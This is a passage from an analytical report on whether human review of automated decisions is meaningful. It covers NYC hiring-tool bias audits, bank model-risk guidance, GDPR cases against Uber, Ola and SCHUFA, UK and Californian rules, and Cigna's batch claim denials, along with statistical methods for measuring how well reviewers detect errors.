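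Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if just one is low, so this result conflicts less with the earlier nine in 386 than it appears to.

They also found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change the impact ratio substantially. In the example above, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 150 / 1,100, or about 0.136, and their impact ratio would be 0.68. If the tool selected all 100 instead, the ratio would be 1.14. The reported 0.75 is therefore compatible with a worse result for women and with one that favours them.

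Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because it assigns every missing applicant to the group in question. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share would be 28%.

New York City's law lets auditors use test data when there is not enough historical data, and Gerchick and colleagues found cases in which the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. The city's rules leave much to the auditor. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules don't settle how auditors should get access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

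Auditors may also pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance on this point because pooled figures can hide what happens in a particular job. A tool might select 100 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The less favoured sex has an impact ratio of 0.5 in each kind of job, but the pooled figures are 150 of 1,000 for each sex, which gives a ratio of 1.

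### The Comptroller checks the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. State auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. Nobody has tested these findings in a hearing, but such a large gap is hard to explain by differences in judgement.

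According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the complaint handling and the accuracy of the compliance reviews. A statement from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on complaints, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain.

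DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Effective challenge in banks

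Banks use models to approve loans, price assets and estimate losses. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, set out how banks should control the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor unrelated to the New York Comptroller.

The guidance centers on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. These resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for a human overseer, but the people who challenge a model examine it as a whole and may never see an individual loan file.

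According to the guidance, people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Banks should therefore also seek criticism from outside the business line.

Under SR 11-7, the people who independently validate a model should generally have no part in building or using it and no stake in whether it passes. They need the technical skill to examine the model and explicit authority to challenge its developers and take their findings to more senior staff. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, except under very tight constraints. Banks should also review each model at least once a year.

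The 2011 text also covers access control and audit logging. Only approved people should be able to change the model's code, and the bank should log every change so that an auditor can examine it. If that code sets the boundary between yellow and red in the earlier loan example, nobody should be able to move the boundary unnoticed.

Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. For example, a model that predicts a 3% default rate on 2,000 loans predicts 60 defaults. If the loans default independently, the usual 95% range is 60 ± 1.96 × √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 45 to 75. Ninety defaults would be well outside that range, and the bank should find out why. The model may have left out something important, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, in which case the defaults were not independent and the range was too narrow.

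Under SR 11-7, banks should record why users override a model's output and track how those decisions turn out. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve on the model, the model probably needs revision. For example, a model might reject 100 applicants because it predicts that 20 of them will default, and analysts might approve them anyway. If only six default, the analysts are probably considering something that the model leaves out.

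But repayment records cover only the overrides that led to a loan, so a bank could follow this part of the guidance carefully and still not know its analysts' detection rate.

### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main ideas of SR 11-7 but drops several of its specific controls.

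| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and organisational standing |
| Validation | Generally by people who neither build nor use the model | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Varies with the model and its use |
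| Comparison with outcomes | Included | Included |
| Overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | No passage on them |
| Changes to code | Restrict and log them | No passage on them |

Supervisors also will not criticize a bank solely for disregarding the new guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple rule-based software with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory, so it could exclude some of the if-then systems that banks use for credit decisions.

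The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It covers a machine-learning model that scores mortgage applications, but not a chatbot that drafts the analyst's assessment of the same application or an agent that collects the documents and recommends a decision. Each bank must determine the controls for such tools through its own risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interprets this to mean that the tools remain subject to the general expectations that apply to any bank activity.

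The agencies said they left these systems out because the technology is new and developing rapidly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies will request information on banks' use of AI, and the consultancy CRA still described that request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026). A commentary in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The complaint seems fair, since an agent that can act on a customer's account arguably needs effective challenge more than a credit score does.

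### Managing risk or measuring results

Local Law 144 is a poor test of result-based regulation because it makes employers publish the results of a hiring tool's bias audit but doesn't bar them from using a tool with poor results. SR 26-2 is an equally poor test of mandatory management rules because banks don't have to follow it. SR 26-2 cites supervisory experience and industry feedback, but no study of whether banks that manage models this way make fewer bad decisions.

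Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based rules because AI tools vary so much, and developers change them so often, that a regulator can't know enough to prescribe the right safeguard for each. If a regulator bans race as an input, for instance, a model can still pick up much the same information from postcodes, and the ban might even stop developers from finding the discrimination.

Variety also makes it difficult to regulate results, because a regulator has to define the result, measure it and have the staff to keep checking. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese notes that voluntary standards tend to call for systems that are "fair" or "safe" without fixing a measure. Even for safety, someone must decide what level is enough. But Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks.

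Their best evidence comes from other industries. They cite a 2007 study by Bennear, which found that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it. A 2017 study by Minor and Parrett found less foodborne illness after food producers had to adopt safety plans. These studies are evidence that compulsory planning can reduce harm, but the researchers could show this only because they had pollution and illness figures that did not come from the plans. Without a comparable measure for AI, a regulator might have no way to tell whether a well-written plan is also a good one.

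Coglianese concedes part of this, describing the evidence on long-term effects as less clear and warning that managers' rigour can fade until the assessments become "rote paperwork exercises". The earlier example of two banks with identical checklists and very different detection rates shows how that could happen without anyone lying.

One of Coglianese and Crum's cases can also support the other side. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her as a pedestrian, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. Perhaps it would have, but the car already had a human overseer, and the review would have had to lead to a test of results,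 in this case whether the software recognises pedestrians in the dark.

Another advantage of results is that outsiders can check them. Using only the published tables, Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. To check a bank's claim that its validators effectively challenged a model, an outsider would need access to the bank's staff and files.

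In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that regulators should concentrate on what AI systems do in use. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, has a commercial interest in the question, having co-founded several AI and data companies. Stoica criticises the EU AI Act, which regulates systems both before release and in use, for relying too heavily on assessment before release. Nobody can anticipate every task or tool that a general system will encounter, so Stoica wants continuous, independent evaluation and rules aimed at demonstrable harm. But rules that apply only after harm is demonstrated may come too late for someone refused a mortgage or a job.

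Measured results can also be manipulated. The audits with random scores are one example, and Wright and colleagues cite air quality research which found that both regulated firms and the third-party auditors meant to check them had fabricated data. An employer that pays its own auditor and can decide afterwards not to publish the results has a similar opportunity.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) helps to separate the cases by examining when a regulator can require tests and then refuse approval, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the company behind it, measure the likely harms, confirm that the tests took place and detect unapproved sales. Drug regulators know, for example, that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell think the most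 advanced general-purpose AI fits these conditions badly, partly because many of its possible harms are unknown.

A hiring tool fits better, because unequal selection is a known harm that can be measured, although measuring it needs better data than many of the audits contain. But New York's DCWP could not reliably find the employers that should have had an audit, and a pass mark of 0.8 would not have helped it do so. A management-based rule would have had the same problem, because the agency would not have known which employers to ask for plans. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. That would stop companies from quietly replacing an old audit, but it would not reveal an employer that had decided the law didn't apply to it. To find those employers, the city would need to require employers to register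 their hiring tools, including those they consider out of scope.

For human oversight, the two approaches can be combined more closely than the dispute suggests, because the detection rate is itself a result. A regulator could require banks to plant errors in their loan files and report how many the analysts catch, while leaving staffing, training and screen design to each bank. Someone other than the banks would have to choose the errors, since banks would have a reason to plant easy ones.

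## Dismissed ride-hailing drivers: when a human check counts in law

New York's hiring law applies only where software largely replaces a recruiter's discretion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, has a similar threshold, and drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court over whether their cases met it.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal would normally be significant enough, but a film recommendation would not. The right also covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

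Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* sets out three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the law permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The company must then provide safeguards, which normally include a way for the person to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

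*Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report on automated decisions in the UK, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely" automated and can also be a legal duty in its own right. Because review can affect whether a decision counts as solely automated, a company has a reason to add a person to the process even if that person never changes anything. Courts and regulators then have to judge whether that person had a real part in the decision.

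### The risk team in Kraków

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, each driver got an individual message, but three of the messages gave no specifics about the alleged breach. Uber told all four that its decision was final. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions. If the decisions were automated, Article 15 of the GDPR entitled the drivers to meaningful information about the logic involved.

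Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software flagged possible fraud, and a specialised team then investigated. According to Uber's account, as summarised in De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, the team used internal protocols and its own experience to confirm or rule out fraud, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. On paper, these are good controls. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted the process as meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim.

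On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found for three of the four drivers. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the ruling, the court required a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and Uber had not shown that its risk team in Kraków contributed "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had supplied no examples of the team's reviews or figures on them, and nobody from the company had been in personal contact with the drivers.

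The appeal court held that Uber had failed to prove that the team was active, without finding that it was idle. The two courts differed mainly over how much proof a company must provide. The lower court accepted a description of the procedure as sufficient, while the appeal court wanted evidence that staff had followed it in a way that could affect the result.

Uber could probably have produced such evidence if the team did what the company said. If the software raised 1,000 fraud signals in a year and the team cleared 300 of the drivers, that would be fairly good evidence that staff could and did overrule the software. If they cleared only two, a court might still want to read some files, since the software could have been right in the other 998 cases.

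Neither figure would show whether the team cleared the right drivers. The legal test is whether a person took a real part in the decision, and a company can pass it even if its conscientious reviewers are often wrong. A driver who did commit fraud can still win under Article 22 if nobody properly reviewed the case.

### Scores, prices and trade secrets

The court ruled on two related cases the same day. In one, drivers for Ola asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the app allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case. In 2021, the district court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision about deductions from drivers' earnings. The legal scholars Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation. The appeal court also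 treated the fraud score and the allocation of rides as automated decisions.

The other case concerned the systems Uber uses to match drivers with passengers, set prices in advance and calculate average ratings. Here the companies could hardly rely on a review team, because the app offers rides within seconds and a team would have no time to review them.

Both companies had reasons to keep the details private. If fraudsters knew that the software flagged the fifth cancelled trip, they could stop at four, and a competitor might copy a pricing formula. But the court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from a drivers' union that supported the case,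 reports that Uber had to disclose the factors it used and their weights "at an aggregate level". That should let a driver see that cancelled trips counted heavily against him without revealing the exact threshold, which a fraudster could exploit.

Uber did not comply to the court's satisfaction. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The penalties concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

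### An €825 million fine

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 after a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case went to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the AP found that no human had intervened at all when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. The AP's case therefore did not depend on the quality of a review. The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough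 about these decisions.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber further argues that the case concerns policies it abandoned years ago (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*).

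The argument about brief suspensions deserves some weight, since a company that suspects fraud may need to act before anyone can investigate. However, a suspended driver loses income from the first hour. A reviewer who later clears him can restore his account, but he recovers the lost income only if the company pays compensation.

The rule behind the fine may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties. It would let a company rely on full automation even where a human could have made the decision. In PPC Land's view, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

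### When the score is already the decision

Uber's reviewers worked for the company that ran the software. In lending, one firm often produces the score and another decides whether to lend, so each can say the other is responsible. In a case that reached the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that it only calculated a probability of repayment and that any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

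The CJEU rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person (National Law Review, *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*). The court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved, in which an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

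Under the alternative, a refused applicant could have asked the lender for the logic of the score, but only SCHUFA would have had it, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because it would not officially have made a decision. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to examine whether German law provided a valid exception.

If the bank in the earlier loan example refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose bureau score is below a certain level, the bureau has probably made an automated decision about them, even if an analyst signed each refusal. A Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, likewise concludes that Article 22 can apply even when a human takes the final decision. If the bank refuses only 60 of the 100, and the analysts' notes show why they approved the rest, the bureau has a better argument that it did not make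 an automated decision.

The CJEU did not set a percentage, and any percentage would be an awkward measure. Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires evidence of whether they examined the files, which an agreement rate, like that of the Spanish police, doesn't provide.

In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Under that wording, routine agreement alone is not enough to make a decision count as solely automated.

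### California narrows its definition

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, spent more than a year deciding how much human involvement should exempt a tool from its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology". A draft from CPPA (2024) covered software whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. Under that definition, the rules could cover a recruiter's scoring tool even if she read every application carefully.

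The CPPA's board approved a narrower text in July 2025. Wagner (2025) reports in *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* that it covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Some businesses still thought this too broad, and the agency answered in *FSOR Appendix B* that the definitions were tailored to protecting consumers' privacy.

The National Law Review lists three conditions a person must meet to count as involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. According to another article in the National Law Review, the work is likely to fall to fairly senior people, because junior staff often lack that authority. That could improve the reviews, but a busy manager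 with several hundred more files to sign could also review them less carefully.

### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the new provisions, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This requirement is broadly consistent with the SCHUFA ruling, which British courts do not have to follow.

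Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most automated decisions, although restrictions remain, mainly for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

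Companies that can lawfully automate decisions may be more honest about doing so, since they have less reason to hire people to click "agree". But a right to challenge a decision helps only those who use it. PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention.

The Act does not define "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying which kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, the Act uses a weaker test, under which a process is "entirely automated" only if it gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A process would fall outside that definition if a reviewer had a working reject button but never used it.

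For everyone else, the fullest interpretation so far is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published in March. It would require a trained reviewer with discretion to assess each decision before the company applies it to the person. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions remain solely automated. In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

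A company that wants to stay outside the British provisions must therefore send every significant decision to a reviewer. Reviewers then see every error, but they may catch a smaller share of them. Reviewing 10,000 applications at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours. An employer with 170 hours of staff time has about one minute for each application, and would have trouble showing that its reviewers assessed anything.

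Many employers may already be in this position without knowing it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

The draft was still not final in August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), published that month, the ICO must follow it with a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases.

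### What the reviewer must do, and how to prove it

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has also published guidance. The draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives the example of a civil servant who once assessed a family's finances by talking to them at home and now sees only an online form. Some situations are too complicated for the form, so the assessor needs freedom to depart from it. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final text of July 2025 covers people, technology, process and governance.

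The table compares these texts and adds records that could serve as evidence. British law requires a record of how the human was involved, but the other records are suggestions.

| Requirement | California's rules | UK draft guidance | Dutch guidance | Records that could help to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Has adequate AI literacy | Training records; results on test cases with known errors |
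| Analysis | Reviews the output and other relevant information | Takes into account the data and factors behind every decision | Considers all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out | Which documents the reviewer opened and for how long; written reasons |
| Authority | Can make or change the decision | Has discretion and authority to alter it | Can overrule the algorithm | Software permissions; past overrides, and whether managers reversed them |
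| Timing | Not a separate part of the definition | Before the decision takes effect | At a suitable point in the process | Time stamps for the output, the review and the decision |

Authority is the easiest of these to document and perhaps the easiest to fake. A permission setting shows that the software would have accepted an override, but an employee may still expect trouble for making one. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding a system. An investigator could look for such penalties by comparing the appraisals of staff who often override the system with those of staff who never do.

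Analysis is harder to prove because it happens in the reviewer's head. A log can show that she opened the trip history and left it on the screen for six minutes, but not that she read it. Written reasons help if they mention something specific to the case, such as a road closure that explains a driver's detour, but the same sentence repeated in 400 files is evidence against the company.

Many of these records fall outside the logs that the EU AI Act requires, and the Act's duty to assign competent people does not require them either. A company could therefore keep every required log and still be unable to answer the question that Uber faced in Amsterdam. It would have to start recording its reviewers' work before a dispute arose, because it can't reconstruct what an employee looked at two years earlier.

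## Insurance denials at Cigna: what review times show

Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it produced no figures on its reviewers' work. The American health insurer Cigna had such figures, and reporters obtained them. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. According to internal records, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

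### Signing denials in batches

Cigna calls the process PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". It uses a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that Cigna accepts as a reason for each. After treating a patient, a clinic sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and software compares the codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, who can sign the denial.

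Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Three doctors signed most of the denials in the two months, and one of them signed 121,000. Reviewing those 121,000 at five minutes each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

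The speed of these reviews was part of the business case. For an ordinary medical denial, a nurse screened the claim and a medical director reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test. Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after considering the change in 2014. Officials expected about 17,800 extra denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A full review of each claim would probably have cost more than it saved.

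Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a PxDx denial for a $350 vitamin D test, even though the test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Few patients appeal, and Cigna estimated in one internal document that 5% would. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals. But that rate is a poor estimate of how many other denials were wrong, since people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. If 15,000 of 300,000 patients appealed and 12,000 won, at least 4% of the denials would have been wrong, but the appeals would be almost no evidence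 about the 285,000 denials that nobody challenged.

### Cigna's answer

Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete". Patients sued the company in July 2023. Three days later, in a press release, Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" for confusion about the process.

In a fuller statement, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology, more than a decade old, that matches codes and uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Cigna says PxDx is meant to pay clinics faster for common, fairly cheap services. It says it uses PxDx for only about 50 services, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for the vitamin D test. The company also says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.

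The company also says that the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A clinic can correct the code and resubmit the claim, or appeal. Most patients pay nothing extra, because clinics in Cigna's network should not bill them for a denied service. According to Cigna, medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, are available to discuss them with the treating doctor, and have no incentive to deny them. It says savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs. Cigna also says that other insurers use similar processes and that PxDx is largely based on those of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

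Some of these points are reasonable. If the 94% figure held in the two months ProPublica examined, PxDx handled about five million claims and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without delay. A wrong denial also does less harm when the patient has already had the test, although a $350 bill still harms the patient. The comparison with Medicare is weaker because, according to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic checks stop payment for wrongly coded claims but do not reject claims on medical grounds.

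Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to oversight, because a doctor who signs a batch of denials relies on the software in much the same way whether it uses a fixed list or a trained model. The label could matter in law, though. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", although matching codes against a list is one in the usual sense of the word. Cigna did admit that it used the process to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

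### The case in court

The patients sued in a federal court in California and want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. They say their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since medical directors used the system to deny the claims.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Taking the allegations as true, as judges do on a motion to dismiss, the judge found that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot oversee the algorithm at all. This is close to the Amsterdam court's view of Uber's "symbolic"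 reviewers, but it rests on still unproved allegations.

The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits and found that three of the six plaintiffs, including the lead plaintiff, had never had a PxDx denial. Every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the clinic, and Cigna showed that its records contained no such letters for those three. The remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms and broke California's unfair competition law.

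Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side sets out its position. It says that medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and that they can work efficiently because the policies already draw on the medical research.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. That month both sides proposed a new timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would have until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027, and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are sharing the questioning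 of Cigna's witnesses.

### What a review time can rule out

Each signature in Cigna's system recorded that a doctor had approved a denial, so an auditor who checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong. But Cigna's records of case volume and review time made the signatures much less convincing as evidence of review. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

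Review times are most useful for showing what reviewers could not have done. If ProPublica's figures are right, Cigna's doctors spent a total of 6,000 minutes on 300,000 denials. If a proper review takes at least one minute, they could have properly reviewed at most 6,000 denials, however they divided their time, so at least 98% did not get a proper review.

An average can't show which claims received attention. If the doctors spent five minutes on each of 1,000 difficult claims and a fifth of a second on each of the other 299,000, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. Batch signing adds to the uncertainty, because a log may contain only one time stamp for 50 denials.

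A fast review may also be sound. Cigna's defence is roughly that a second might be enough when the only question is whether a code appears on a list, because the people who wrote the list have already made the medical judgements. However, a doctor who only repeats the software's comparison can't catch cases where the patient's file contains a good reason for the test but the bill has the wrong code.

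A long recorded review time doesn't prove that the reviewer examined the file carefully, since the file may stay open while the reviewer is at lunch. Once staff know that their employer measures review time, some may leave files open on purpose.

Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI governance software, recommends looking at review time alongside the override rate. Kovrr considers very short reviews combined with very few overrides the strongest available sign that oversight has stopped working, though neither figure means much alone. It also suggests watching whether overrides decline as reviewers get used to a system. These checks take little effort because most organisations already have the data, but they can mislead. Overrides may decline because the software has improved, and a reviewer with a high override rate may be reversing correct decisions.

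Agreement between reviewers is even easier to misread, because doctors can agree without reading the claims. If two doctors each reverse 2% of denials at random, they will agree on about 96% of the claims (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02), and if both approve every denial, they will agree on 100%.

Large differences between doctors' reversal rates are more informative. If one doctor reverses 10% of denials and another reverses 0.1%, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes, provided they get comparable claims. The insurer would therefore have to assign claims at random. A doctor who sees mostly chemical peels might have good reason to reverse fewer denials than one who sees mostly nerve tests.

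### Planting known errors

Planting errors, as suggested earlier for the bank's loan files, measures how often reviewers catch them. Kovrr calls it the only direct test of whether anyone is looking. It is also one way to do the automation-bias testing that the draft European standard covers.

For an insurer, a planted error might be a claim for a medical test that the software has marked for denial, even though the invented patient file shows that the test was necessary. Independent doctors would agree on the right answer in advance. If a reviewer receives 50 of these cases and catches 30, the detection rate is 60%.

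Fifty cases leave a good deal of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small samples, gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.6, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.638 ± 0.141) / 1.077, or about 46% to 72%. A colleague who catches 35 of 50 has an interval of about 56% to 81%. These ranges overlap so much that a manager shouldn't rank the two on this test. Ten reviewers who catch 300 of 500 errors between them have a narrower range of about 56% to 64%, so the method measures a department more precisely than a single reviewer.

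The test must also include correct denials. Otherwise a doctor who reverses everything would score 100%.

At Cigna, the results of a test like this would have depended on what the screen showed as well as on the doctors. If medical directors saw only the codes, they could not have found a reason for a medical test that appeared only in the patient's file, even if a rule had required them to spend five minutes on each claim. Access to the file might have helped them.

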